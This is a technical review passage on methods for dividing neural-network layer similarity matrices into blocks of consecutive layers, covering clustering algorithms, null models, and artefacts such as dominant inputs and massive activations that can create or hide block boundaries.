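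Gao and colleagues did this with distances for ResNet9, a small image network, plotting how far each recording site was from the one before it. They single out changes in the GW distance at the third, fifth and last convolutional layers. They prefer GW to the other measures here because these changes matched what they saw in the activations for a picture of a ship, whose outline blurred and then disappeared. This is weak evidence because it rests on one picture judged by eye. The number of channels also doubles at the fifth convolutional layer and halves at the last, so the architecture may account for part of the change at both.

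The researcher chooses how large a drop in similarity marks a boundary, but the same network before training can provide a scale. For BERT, Gao and colleagues compared the histogram of distances between reviews at each layer with the histogram at the previous layer, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another. The divergence was 1.58 at layer 9 of the model fine-tuned on Yelp reviews, but never exceeded 0.11 in the model before fine-tuning.

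The main weakness of this procedure is that it ignores most of the matrix. A network of 12 layers has 66 pairs of layers, of which only 11 are adjacent. Suppose layer 4 differs from every other layer, but layers 5 and 6 closely resemble layers 1 to 3. The list contains two drops, one on each side of layer 4, which suggests three blocks. Only the entries for non-adjacent layers show that the first and third blocks are similar. The procedure can also miss a transition spread over several layers, because each drop may be small.

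Layer 4 causes any drop in similarity between the representations after layers 3 and 4. All the procedures described here count layer 4 as the first layer of the new block. High similarity within the block of layers 4 to 6 therefore means that layers 5 and 6 changed the representation little, not that all three layers did.

### Spectral clustering

Spectral clustering uses the whole matrix. It treats the layers as points in a network of links, where the strength of each link is the similarity of the two layers, and looks for groups with strong links inside and weak ones between. To form two groups, it gives each layer i a number vᵢ so as to minimise

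Σ S(i, j) (vᵢ − vⱼ)²

The numbers assigned to the layers must sum to zero, and their squares must have a fixed sum, so the layers can't all receive the same number. Very similar layers receive nearly equal numbers because the formula heavily penalizes differences between them. The algorithm groups the layers by these numbers. For more than two groups, it computes several such lists of numbers and runs an ordinary clustering algorithm on them.

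The numbers are proportional to 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1 for the stepped matrix and to 1, 0.42, 0.12, −0.12, −0.42, −1 for the drifting matrix. In both cases, grouping by sign puts layers 1 to 3 in one group and layers 4 to 6 in the other. The partition is therefore the same for a network with two stages and a network with none. The numbers are worth plotting before they are discarded, because they form two flat steps for the first network and a slope for the second.

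Gao and colleagues applied spectral clustering to the BERT model fine-tuned on Yelp and obtained two groups, layers 1 to 8 and layers 9 to 12. Because GW is a distance, they first had to convert the matrix to similarities. The choice of conversion can affect the groups. Taking the reciprocal turns distances of 0.01 and 0.1 into similarities of 100 and 10, so the closest pairs dominate. Subtracting every distance from the largest one leaves the two pairs almost equally similar.

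Spectral clustering ignores the order of the layers, so its groups need not consist of consecutive layers. BERT's layers happened to fall into two consecutive runs, but in the transformer that Gao and colleagues trained on arithmetic, recording sites 12 to 19 resembled sites 45 to 51, while the sites in between were quite different. A group containing both runs may mean that the network performs a similar operation at two depths. But a researcher looking for stages needs blocks of consecutive layers, and would have to split the group into its two runs or use an algorithm that only considers consecutive layers.

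### The contiguous max-cut

Jacobs and colleagues use such an algorithm, which they call a contiguous max-cut. The researcher chooses the number of blocks k. The algorithm then finds the partition into k runs of consecutive layers with the highest total score, where the score of a block from layer i to layer j is the average of its part of the matrix:

g(i, j) = (sum of S(p, q) for all p and q from i to j) / n²

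Here n is the number of layers in the block. The average includes the diagonal, so a single-layer block always scores 1.

For the stepped matrix, a cut after layer 3 produces two blocks of three layers. Each has three entries of 1 and six of 0.9, which average 0.933, so the total is 1.867. A cut after layer 1 scores 1 for the single layer and 0.728 for the other five. These are the totals for every possible cut, along with an alternative score explained below:

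| Cut after layer | Stepped, max-cut score | Drifting, max-cut score | Stepped, length-weighted score | Drifting, length-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 5 | 1.728 | 1.840 | 4.640 | 5.200 |
| 2 or 4 | 1.725 | 1.825 | 5.000 | 5.400 |
| 3 | 1.867 | 1.822 | 5.600 | 5.467 |

The max-cut finds the right boundary in the stepped matrix. In the drifting matrix, it cuts off an end layer. This isn't peculiar to six layers. If similarity falls by d with every step through a network of L layers, a cut into blocks of n and m layers scores

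2 − (d/3)(L − 1/n − 1/m)

which is highest when one of the blocks has a single layer. Every block counts equally in the total, whatever its length, so a one-layer block adds a perfect score of 1 while hardly affecting the long block beside it. Jacobs and colleagues allow for a minimum block length, which prevents one-layer blocks. With a minimum of two layers, however, the algorithm simply cuts the drifting matrix after layer 2 or layer 4.

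Dividing by n² does solve a worse problem. Plain sums favour cuts near the end because these separate fewer pairs of layers. Even in the stepped matrix, a plain sum would cut off an end layer, with a total of 19.2 compared with 16.8 for the correct boundary. The equivalence that Jacobs and colleagues describe, between maximising similarity within blocks and minimising it across the cut, is strictly true only of plain sums, where any similarity not within a block must lie across the cut.

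Dividing each block's sum by n instead of n² is a compromise between the two. This is the length-weighted score in the table, which weights each block by its number of layers. It comes from change-point detection, the branch of statistics that splits a time series into segments where the data behave alike. Arlot, Celisse and Harchaoui (2012) use it in *A Kernel Multiple Change-point Algorithm via Model Selection* for any data with a suitable similarity measure, including texts, images and graphs. The score finds the boundary in the stepped matrix by a wide margin. In a steady drift, it always cuts as close to the middle as possible, which is no more correct than cutting off an end layer.

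A partition is therefore more informative when it differs from the one the algorithm would produce for a steady drift. Jacobs and colleagues used the max-cut to divide DINOv2, a 12-layer vision transformer, after layer 7. A steady drift would have put the cut near one end, so the matrix must contain some unevenness. The same boundary would have been less surprising with the length-weighted score, because layer 7 is close to the middle, where that score would cut a steady drift.

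The margin between the best cut and the next best also helps in judging a boundary. With the max-cut, the margin is 0.139 in the stepped matrix and zero in the drifting matrix, where the cuts after layers 1 and 5 are tied. With the length-weighted score, the margins are 0.6 and 0.067, respectively. Published partitions would be easier to judge if papers also reported the scores of the alternatives, which the algorithm has to compute anyway.

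For a network of 12 layers, there are only 165 ways to form four blocks, so a computer can try them all. The number grows quickly with more recording sites. Dividing the 93 sites of the arithmetic network into ten blocks can be done in about 870 billion ways. Jacobs and colleagues avoid this search with dynamic programming, which builds the best partition of the whole network from the best partitions of its earlier layers. Let best(t, j) be the highest total for dividing layers 1 to j into t blocks. Then

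best(1, j) = g(1, j)

best(t, j) = max over i of [best(t − 1, i) + g(i + 1, j)]

The second line tries every possible last block, from layer i + 1 to layer j, and adds its score to the best total found for the layers before it. The algorithm also records which i gave the best total each time, so it can trace the boundaries back from the last layer.

To compute g quickly, the algorithm first builds a table that stores, for each position, the sum of all entries above and to the left of it. Summing any block then takes four look-ups, regardless of the block's size. The whole search takes about kL² steps, or about 86,000 for ten blocks and 93 sites, and finds the exact optimum for the chosen score.

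### A threshold on the end layers

Tomar and colleagues choose how much change to allow within a block instead of choosing the number of blocks. Their matrix contains cosine distances (one minus cosine similarity). A run of layers from s to e is an acceptable block if the distance between layers s and e is at most a threshold ε. Among all partitions into acceptable blocks, the algorithm takes the one with the fewest blocks. If several are tied, it takes the one in which the largest distance between a block's first and last layers is smallest. Dynamic programming also works here.

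With ε = 0.2, the method divides the stepped matrix into layers 1 to 3 and 4 to 6, because distances within each group are 0.1 and the ends of any block that crossed the boundary would be 0.5 apart. In the drifting matrix, the ends of a block are 0.1 apart for each step between them, so a block can have at most three layers. The only way to cover six layers with two blocks is again 1 to 3 and 4 to 6. Both matrices give the same partition, so you can't tell from the partitions alone which network had stages.

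Varying ε helps to distinguish the stepped matrix from the drifting one. As ε rises from zero, the stepped matrix goes from six blocks to two at ε = 0.1 and stays at two until it becomes one block at 0.5. The drifting matrix goes from six blocks to three at 0.1, two at 0.2 and one at 0.5. A deeper network with a steady drift would have more intermediate counts. Tomar and colleagues plot the number of blocks against ε for four vision transformers and show that it falls as ε rises. A count that persists over a wide range of thresholds after a sudden fall is a better candidate than one that happens to appear at the chosen threshold.

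The same ε can be stricter in one network than in another. If a constant offset raises every cosine similarity in a matrix, as can happen without centring, more layers will fit within the threshold and the method will return fewer blocks.

Tomar and colleagues' algorithm also doesn't fully check their definition of a redundant block. The definition requires every pair of layers in the block to be within ε of each other, but the algorithm checks only the two end layers. This is enough when the representation drifts steadily, because the ends are then the most distant pair. It can fail when the representation moves away and comes back. For example, three layers could pass because layers 1 and 3 are 0.05 apart, even if layer 2 is 0.4 from both. Checking the largest distance within each block would fix this with little extra computation. Tomar and colleagues call their partitioning an approximation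 and write that better ways of finding blocks improve the compressed networks built from those blocks.

### Choosing the number of blocks

The max-cut score cannot determine how many blocks there are, because with average cosine similarity, splitting a block never lowers the total. For the stepped matrix, the score is 0.717 with one block, 1.867 with two and 6 with six, where each block is a single layer and scores the maximum of 1. Jacobs and colleagues therefore run the algorithm for two, three and four blocks and do not use the score to choose between them.

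The length-weighted score has the same problem, but it has a more useful interpretation. If similarity is a dot product, the number of layers minus this score is the total squared distance between each layer and the average of its block. This is the scatter that remains within the blocks. The lowest achievable scatter is:

| Number of blocks | Stepped matrix | Drifting matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.70 | 1.17 |
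| 2 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A second block removes 76% of the scatter in the stepped matrix, and each further block removes very little. In the drifting matrix, the second block also removes the most scatter, 54%, but the curve of scatter against number of blocks bends more gradually. Looking for a bend in this curve is a common way to choose the number of groups in clustering, but the curve can bend even when there are no groups, as it does for the drifting matrix.

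Arlot and colleagues replace the judgement by eye with a penalty. For L layers divided into D blocks, they minimise

scatter / L + (1/L) [c₁ log C(L − 1, D − 1) + c₂ D]

where C(L − 1, D − 1) is the number of possible partitions into D blocks. The logarithm is there because the best of many partitions will fit well partly by luck. The other term charges a fixed amount for each block. Arlot and colleagues prove that the resulting partition is almost as accurate as the best one available, and the guarantee holds for any length of series, including short ones.

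The guarantee doesn't carry over to layers, because the proof assumes independent observations and neighbouring layers in a residual network share most of their content. The constants c₁ and c₂ then have no obvious values. If we leave out the logarithm, c₂ = 1 correctly gives two blocks for the stepped matrix and one for the drifting matrix, but c₂ = 0.5 gives the drifting matrix two blocks as well. The theory gives no reason to prefer 1 over 0.5, so a researcher would have to set the constant by testing the method on cases that are known to have no stages.

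Networks also have far fewer layers than most time series have observations. *New efficient algorithms for multiple change-point detection with kernels* (2017) notes that its procedure depends on a maximum number of segments, which the user must set. For data on DNA copy numbers, where one rarely expects more than 10 changes per chromosome, it suggests allowing 100 or 200 segments. A network of 12 layers can have at most 12 blocks, so the limit cannot be set that far above the expected number. The logarithm also falls back to zero when every layer is its own block, because there is only one such division. With c₁ = c₂ = 0.1 and no upper limit, the penalty would divide the stepped matrix into six blocks.

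Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they divide a recording of brain activity into periods. In *Discovering event structure in continuous narrative perception and memory*, Baldassano, Chen and colleagues (2017) looked for moments when activity shifted from one stable pattern to another as people followed a story. They did this without using a description of the story, much as a layer similarity matrix can reveal blocks without a target function. They found that short events in sensory regions were nested within longer events in regions that perform more abstract processing.

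Their tool is a hidden Markov model, which estimates the probability that the brain region is in each of several unobserved states at each moment. The researcher sets the number of states. *Repeated Viewing of a Narrative Movie Changes Event Timescales in The Brain*, for example, fits separate models with 2 to 10 states to each part of the brain. According to *BrainIAK*, a paper on a software package that includes the method, the model assumes that a region is always in some discrete state. It can therefore estimate where states begin and end, but it can't establish on its own that they exist. The same would be true of a model fitted to the layers of a network.

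Geerligs, van Gerven and Güçlü, in *Detecting neural state transitions underlying event segmentation*, present a later method, greedy state boundary search, as an alternative way to locate the transitions. It also offers a way to choose the number of states. The algorithm, as described in *Tracking causal pathways in TMS-evoked brain responses*, starts with the whole recording as one state and tries a boundary at every time point. For each candidate, it averages the activity within each state and correlates each time point with the average of its own state. It keeps the best boundary and repeats the process. Because it adds boundaries one at a time, an early choice can prevent it from finding the best overall partition. *Temporal propagation of neural state boundaries in naturalistic context* uses an improved version that can add two boundaries at once and move existing ones by a single time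 point.

Greedy state boundary search uses the t-distance to determine when to stop. This measure compares the similarity of moments within a state with the similarity of moments in consecutive states. Unlike the max-cut score, it does not automatically improve with more states, because splitting a real state in two creates consecutive states that are alike. A simplified version for layers is the average similarity of pairs within blocks minus the average for pairs in neighbouring blocks. For the stepped matrix, the best partition into two blocks scores 0.40 and the best into three 0.30, so the measure gives the correct number of blocks, two.

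The measure is also highest at two blocks for the drifting matrix, at 0.17 compared with 0.11 for three. It is undefined for a single block, which has no neighbour to compare with, so a separate test is needed to determine whether a network has no boundaries.

### Testing a boundary

The main alternative to a boundary is a smooth drift across layers, so the most useful null model is a matrix that drifts as much as the real one, but evenly. Replacing each entry with the average of all entries at the same distance from the diagonal produces this matrix. This keeps the average similarity at each layer distance but gives layers 1 and 2 the same similarity as layers 5 and 6. The researcher then runs the partition algorithm on both matrices and compares the scores.

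For the stepped matrix, the averages are 0.82 for adjacent layers, 0.7 for layers two apart and 0.5 for the rest. The best max-cut score on the null matrix is 1.750, for a cut that removes an end layer, compared with 1.867 for the real boundary. The drifting matrix is already constant along each diagonal, so its null matrix is identical and the difference is zero. This comparison distinguishes the two networks, which spectral clustering and the threshold method partitioned in the same way.

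A single null matrix doesn't show how much the score would vary by chance. To measure that, one can shuffle the entries among pairs of layers the same distance apart, instead of averaging them. The stepped matrix allows 30 arrangements. Its own best score, 1.867, is the highest of the 30, and the next highest is 1.825, so a random arrangement has a 1 in 30 chance of scoring this well. With 12 layers there are too many arrangements to list, but a few thousand random ones would be enough.

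Shuffling can make a real matrix look more unusual than it is, because entries in the same row share a layer and tend to rise and fall together, and shuffling destroys that pattern. A safer null would simulate a network's running sum, adding random updates of the same size as the real ones and computing a new matrix each time. But if that size is held constant through depth, a network whose updates simply grow larger towards the end will look unusual against this null even without distinct stages.

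Comparing the network with an untrained copy, which has random weights, helps show whether a boundary comes from the architecture. The copy has the same widths, residual connections and normalisation, so a boundary that appears in both probably does. Gao and colleagues compared a trained ResNet9 with a randomly initialised one. The control is useful even for tests that seem to measure function. When Jacobs and colleagues trained surrogates that reuse a few layers, the surrogates reproduced the activations of untrained vision transformers better than those of trained ones. If a boundary appears only in the trained network, training produced it, but it may reflect uneven drift across the layers rather than separate functional components.

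Jacobs and colleagues also compared the max-cut with random partitions. They trained surrogates of a 12-layer vision transformer using the max-cut partition and ten random partitions into consecutive blocks. The max-cut surrogates were often more than one standard deviation more accurate than the random ones. This suggests that the positions of the boundaries matter, but random partitions are a fairly weak baseline. A random partition may require one reused layer to approximate ten or eleven others, which is probably difficult wherever the true boundaries are. Moving each boundary by one or two layers would be a harder test. With two blocks, there are only 11 possible partitions of 12 layers, so it would be possible to train a surrogate for each and report where the max-cut ranks.

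To test whether a boundary depends on the particular sample, the researcher can draw a new set of inputs, or repeatedly resample the original set, and count how often each boundary returns. Resampling should keep all the tokens of an input together. It is also better to choose the boundary on one half of the inputs and measure its margin on the other half, because the highest-scoring boundary's score is partly due to chance. Inputs of a different kind test whether the boundary holds more broadly. If it disappears on them, this is a finding about the network rather than a failure of the method.

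A boundary that is stable across inputs does not rule out a drift, though. Jacobs and colleagues placed boundaries using 10,000 images, and Tomar and colleagues used 10,000 image tiles of tissue in their work on pathology. With that many images, there may be very little sampling noise left. The threshold method would then make the same arbitrary choice on every run, dividing a drifting network between layers 3 and 4.

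Training the network again from different random weights takes the most compute of any check, but it matters most for a general claim about an architecture or training method. If the boundary moves from layer 4 to layer 9 between runs, it may still be real in each network, but it is not a property of the design. Repeating only the surrogate's training with new seeds doesn't test this, because the original network and its similarity matrix stay the same. Two runs can also agree without a real boundary. A network of 12 layers has 11 places for a single boundary, so two random choices would match about 9% of the time, but two networks whose representations change steadily across layers would match much more often, because the length-weighted score would put the boundary in the middle of both. The runs should therefore agree on the boundary's position, and the boundary in each run should score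 better than that run's null model.

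## Artefacts that create blocks and components the matrix misses

A block can recur in every sample of inputs and be clearly stronger than a null model predicts without marking a stage of computation. A few unusual inputs, the architecture, or the mix of inputs can each produce such a block.

### A few inputs can determine the whole matrix

It helps to rewrite linear CKA in terms of principal components, the directions in which a layer's activations vary, ordered from most variance to least. For layer X, let λᵢ be the variance along component i, and let uᵢ list the positions of the n inputs along it, scaled to length 1. Let μⱼ and vⱼ be the same quantities for layer Y. In the form that Nguyen and colleagues take from Kornblith and colleagues,

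CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / (√(Σᵢ λᵢ²) √(Σⱼ μⱼ²))

Each term measures how similarly one component of X and one component of Y arrange the inputs, weighted by the product of their variances. When one component accounts for nearly all the variance in each layer, the other terms become negligible and CKA reduces to (u₁ · v₁)², which compares only the two dominant components.

A component can determine the score with much less of the variance than that, and a few inputs can produce such a component. Suppose 990 of 1,000 inputs have activations of length 1, spread evenly over 50 directions, and the other ten have activations of length 10, all in one further direction. Those ten inputs account for half the variance. If another layer arranges the 990 in an unrelated way but again gives the same ten large activations in a separate direction, CKA between the two layers is still about 0.98,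 compared with about 0.05 without the ten. Debiasing doesn't help, because it leaves out only each input's product with itself, and the ten inputs also have large products with one another.

Nguyen and colleagues found this situation in real networks when they investigated what caused the blocks in large ResNets (2022). The layers in a block shared a first principal component, but this component was very different in a second network trained from other random weights. In a ResNet-164 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they projected every test image onto the first component of a layer inside the block. Most projections were small, but some images, which they called dominant datapoints, had projections orders of magnitude larger than the median. Mostly the same images dominated at layers 250 and 500. Networks without a block had no separate group of extreme images, and the images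 with the largest projections differed between layers.

Leaving the most dominant 10% of images out of the analysis eliminated the block in all three ResNet-164 training runs examined. In one run, leaving out 1% was enough. The networks did not change, so the block depended on which images went into the matrix.

The dominant images had blue backgrounds in one run and white backgrounds in another. To test whether the colour itself was responsible, Nguyen and colleagues copied the top left pixel of a dominant image across the whole picture. The resulting plain blue image activated the first network more strongly than the original photograph did, while a plain white one had a much smaller effect. The second network showed the opposite pattern. In networks trained on tissue scans, the dominant images shared a clear pink background or large dark spots.

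Changing the kernel, the function that scores how alike two inputs are within a layer, did not solve the problem. Nguyen and colleagues recomputed CKA with two other kernels. The cosine kernel ignores the length of the activations but still separates dominant images from the rest, because the dominant ones point in similar directions. The RBF kernel treats all distant images as equally dissimilar, so a dominant image looks unlike every other image, including other dominant ones. The linear kernel gave particularly strong blocks, but removing the dominant images eliminated the large blocks under every kernel. GW may be vulnerable in another way. It compares raw distances, so a few inputs that suddenly move far from the rest could produce a boundary.

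Changes to training also reduced the blocks. Randomly altering the colours of the training images weakened them. A penalty that applied whenever a layer's first component exceeded 20% of the variance removed them, with no loss of accuracy:

| Network and training data | Standard training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| ResNet-56, 6% of CIFAR-10 | 77.8% | 79.2% |
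| ResNet-224, CIFAR-100 | 74.0% | 75.2% |

These networks evidently don't need the block to classify images well. It is less clear that losing the block improved them, because the penalty may have had other effects, as Nguyen and colleagues point out.

Retraining the network is the usual check, but their results also show that two runs can have blocks in similar places that carry different signals. In a ResNet-110 trained for 300 epochs, the heatmap looked much the same from epoch 20 on, while the representations inside the block and the images that dominated them kept changing until much later. The block's layers are therefore worth comparing between runs, as well as its position.

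One can find dominant datapoints by plotting the inputs' projections onto the first principal component of a layer in the middle of the block. If a few inputs stand far apart, one should recompute the matrix without the top 1% of inputs, then without the top 10%, and, as a control, without the same number of random inputs. If the block remains after the top inputs are removed, that is evidence that its layers arrange typical inputs similarly. A block that disappears may still be informative, since these layers did carry a signal about background colour, but it is no reason to think that they form a stage in the processing of other images. Nguyen and colleagues mostly studied large networks trained on small datasets and left language models to later work.

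### Massive activations in language models

In many language models, a few tokens develop activations thousands of times larger than typical ones. This usually happens at the first token, which is often a marker for the beginning of the text. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) links these massive activations to attention sinks, where attention heads direct most of their attention to an uninformative token, and to compression, where the token vectors in the middle layers vary along very few directions.

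They prove that one massive token is sufficient for compression. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let α be the share of R that lies along the first token's direction, and σ₁² the total squared activation along whichever single direction captures the most. Then

σ₁² ≥ M + αR

This is because the total along the first token's direction is exactly M + αR, and the best direction captures at least as much. If a text has 1,000 tokens and the first token's vector is 1,000 times as long as each of the others, one direction contains at least 99.9% of the total.

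Across six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, the norm of the first token's representation typically grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in layers 0 to 5, and compression began at the same point. To test whether this growth causes the compression, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first feed-forward network's contribution to that token in Llama 3 8B. Entropy, which is low when a few directions dominate, then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared.

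They propose that language models work in three phases. Tokens exchange information broadly in roughly the first 20% of layers, compression lasts until about 85%, and refinement follows as the other tokens grow to a size similar to that of the massive tokens. They measured tokens within each layer and did not compute a layer similarity matrix, but their phases could appear in one as three blocks. If each row of a representation is a token, the massive tokens will dominate CKA throughout the middle layers. Pooling many texts doesn't dilute the effect, because each text adds its own massive token and these tokens resemble one another. The block could also have a sharp edge, since *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that massive activations emerge abruptly within a single layer and then keep a stable direction.

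Such a middle block would be partly real, since attention sinks do limit how much information tokens exchange, but it could hide other changes. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues read answers to multiple-choice questions directly from intermediate layers, accuracy in sufficiently large models stayed flat until about 40–60% of the way through the network, then rose sharply within the compressed phase. They don't treat this rise as a boundary because no massive activation appears or disappears there, but someone looking for functional stages would want to find it.

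The block could also disappear while the attention pattern remains. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that rearranging the normalisation steps can suppress massive activations while preserving attention sinks. Such a model's CKA matrix would presumably lose the massive tokens' contribution.

This artefact could affect recent methods. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) places boundaries where the difference between consecutive rows of a CKA matrix peaks, and the layer in which a token becomes massive could produce such a peak. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) computes linear CKA at 11 sites per layer from all tokens except padding, which would include a massive first token.

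Averaging the tokens of each text can worsen the artefacts. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that it gave a cosine similarity of about 1.000 for almost any pair of words, including random pairs, because one early token dominated the average. Centring would fully remove that token's contribution only if the texts had equal lengths. If every text begins with the same marker, and tokens can attend only to earlier ones, the marker's vector is identical in every text, but it contributes twice as much to an average of ten tokens as to an average of twenty. The first principal component could then reflect little more than the length of the text.

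Averaging the cosine similarity between each token's activations at two layers is safer because every token counts equally, so a few can hardly change the average. Large activations can still distort cosine similarity if they are common. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) explains that two vectors with a very large entry in the same position point in nearly the same direction, almost regardless of their other entries.

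To check for this artefact, a researcher can plot the length of every token's vector at every layer. The researcher then drops the first token and any other token whose length is far above the median at some layer, and recomputes the matrix using the same remaining tokens at every layer. If a block remains, its layers represent ordinary tokens similarly. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* excluded the first position for this reason.

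### Small updates in a residual network

Even without unusual inputs, small updates in a residual network can produce a block whose layers share no function. Tomar and colleagues therefore argue against reading a block as one operation applied repeatedly.

A similarity matrix can show two clear blocks even when no two layers add updates in similar directions. Suppose the vector after layer 1 of a ten-layer network has length 1. Layers 2 to 5 each add an update of length 0.2, layer 6 adds one of length 1.5, and layers 7 to 10 each add one of length 0.2. Every update is perpendicular to everything before it. Cosine similarity is then above 0.92 among layers 1 to 5 and above 0.97 among layers 6 to 10, but only 0.53 to 0.58 between the two groups. The boundary between the blocks reflects a real difference, because layer 6 changes the representation far more than its neighbours do, but layers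 7 to 10 have only the small size of their updates in common.

Updates also vary in size across the layers of real networks. Tomar and colleagues measured a 63-fold increase in vector length from the first layer to the last in DINOv3, a vision transformer. In the late layers of the self-supervised models they examined, the update was longer than the vector it was added to. A late boundary in such a model could come from the size of the updates alone.

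The null model for testing this should be a simulated running sum that keeps the measured size of each layer's update for each input and randomises only its direction. If the same blocks appear, update size is enough to explain them. If the real block is stronger than the simulated one, the directions matter too, perhaps because later updates partly cancel earlier ones. The block would then be a property of how the updates combine, and surrogate experiments would still be needed to test whether its layers do one job.

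### Structure inherited from the inputs

Layers can also look alike because similarities between the inputs carry over into all of them. Two nearly identical photographs are likely to produce similar activations in the first few layers of almost any network. Cui, Kumar and colleagues demonstrated this in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022). They made two random networks by twice adding heavy random noise to all the weights of a trained ResNet. The first layers of these two networks had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and a fine-tuned version of it.

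Their correction starts with K₀, the table of similarities between the raw inputs. From each layer's own table K, they subtract the part that K₀ predicts linearly:

dK = K − αK₀

Here α minimises the sum of the squared remaining entries. The method then removes any negative eigenvalues from dK, because CKA needs a valid kernel, and computes CKA as usual. The score fell to 0.43 for the random networks but only to 0.72 for the trained and fine-tuned pair.

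The 0.99 figure probably overstates how much the structure of the inputs matters, because Cui and colleagues computed it from only 20 images and without debiasing. Their larger experiment gives better evidence. They compared a network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and counted how many of these pairs scored significantly higher than pairs of random networks. Averaged over the parts of the network, the correction raised this share from 24% to 50%. The gain came from the earlier parts. In the last four, no pairs scored significantly higher, with or without the correction.

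Cui and colleagues expect their correction to make little difference when all the inputs come from one domain, as they usually do for a layer similarity matrix. The risk is greater with a mixed set. If half the inputs are restaurant reviews and half are computer code, the difference between the two may account for most of the variance at every layer. Layers that separate reviews from code will then look similar, even if they represent individual reviews very differently.

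Two checks need little computation. The first is to include the raw inputs, or a language model's token embeddings, as an extra site in the matrix. If they fall within the first block, its layers have largely kept the arrangement they received. The second is to compute the matrix separately for reviews and code. If a block remains in both matrices, and after the correction, that is evidence that the network itself produced the arrangement.

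Cui and colleagues tried subtracting the previous layer's table instead of the input's, to isolate what each layer adds. They found that this helped to distinguish trained from random networks in deeper layers, but warn that it discards information from all earlier layers and eventually can no longer represent functional similarity.

### Changing CKA without changing behaviour

A boundary can be as misleading as a block. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) start from two identical copies of a representation. In one copy, they leave a subset S of the inputs in place and move all the others a distance c in one direction. If S contains a fraction ρ of the inputs, at most half, then linear CKA between the copies approaches

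(ρ / (1 − ρ)) × (‖mean of S‖² / mean of ‖x‖²) × √D

as c grows. Here x stands for the centred activations and D for their effective number of dimensions. The subset can be a single input, because centring makes moving all the others equivalent to moving that one away from them. With 10,000 inputs, D = 100 and an outlier that began at a typical length, CKA falls to about 0.001, even though the other 9,999 inputs are arranged exactly as before. The next layer can ignore the change entirely if its weights are perpendicular to the direction of movement.

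The same theorem covers a less artificial case. If a linear classifier can separate two groups of inputs, one group can move in a direction that leaves the dividing line and the margin around it unchanged. The classifier then works as well as before, but CKA drops.

Davari and colleagues also describe an optimisation procedure that raises or lowers CKA while hardly changing a network's behaviour. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues reports that several layers can be manipulated at once to reach CKA scores chosen in advance, with almost no effect on functional similarity. A heatmap's pattern of blocks therefore doesn't determine what the network does. But these manipulations are deliberate, and ordinary training doesn't optimise for a misleading heatmap, so the results don't show how often CKA fails to reflect behaviour.

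In tests on ordinary networks, CKA seems to be related to function in general, but not closely enough to show whether a particular boundary matters. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), checked whether similarity measures follow differences in function, such as how accurately a probe can read information from a layer. On their vision tasks, CKA did about as well as orthogonal Procrustes, which measures the distance left after the best possible rotation. But CKA could miss the removal of low-variance components that a probe needed, as Davari and colleagues recount. Klabunde and colleagues found no measure that was consistently best across such studies. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compares CKA with stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another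 and tests the result, and reports that the two can differ significantly.

A researcher can test a suspicious boundary by finding the direction in which the layers on either side differ most, removing it from the activations, and running the rest of the network. If the output hardly changes, the drop in similarity had little to do with behaviour; otherwise, the boundary involves something that later layers use. For a suspicious block, removing the largest principal components from every layer and recomputing CKA is more useful, because they may be hiding a change in the smaller ones.

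### Functions in parallel and functions spread over layers

Even a matrix free of artefacts has only one number for each pair of sites, so it cannot describe two functions that change at different depths. If one result accounts for 80% of each layer's variance and another for 20%, CKA stays at 0.94 when the network replaces the smaller result with something unrelated. If the larger result stays the same for ten layers while the smaller one changes three times, the heatmap will show a single block.

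Recording individual attention heads can separate functions that happen to occupy different heads. It doesn't help when they share the same neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for functions that occupy different subspaces, or sets of directions, of one layer. They train a matrix Q that transforms the layer's activations h into three parts:

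Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_rest)

The aim is for z_A to serve one function and z_B another. In the strictest version, Q can only sort the neurons into groups. A looser version allows Q to be any rotation, and the loosest allows any invertible linear map, with a limit on how much more it can stretch some directions than others.

Saha and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from small recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. They deleted one part of a network at a time and measured whether this damaged one task but spared another. In the networks that used tanh activations, an index of this selectivity was 0.00 for groups of neurons, 0.37 for rotated subspaces and 0.47 for general linear subspaces. Functions that seemed inseparable when groups of neurons were deleted were therefore partly separable when subspaces were deleted.

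For language models, Saha and colleagues used pairs of sentences. A sentence and its paraphrase should be close together in a subspace for meaning, while two sentences with the same grammatical template but different words should be close in a subspace for syntax. The separation held at every layer of the models they examined. If the network processes syntax and meaning in parallel throughout, no boundary between layers will separate them. This evidence is weaker because they tested which sentences were neighbours in each subspace but did not delete the subspaces to see what the model could no longer do. They also note that paraphrases often share words, which makes the subspace for meaning easier to find.

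The method requires the researcher to know both functions in advance, here syntax and meaning, and to assemble sentences that vary in only one of them. It therefore can't replace a search that starts without a target function, but it could follow one. If a block seems to contain two functions, the researcher can learn a subspace for each and compute a separate layer similarity matrix in each subspace.

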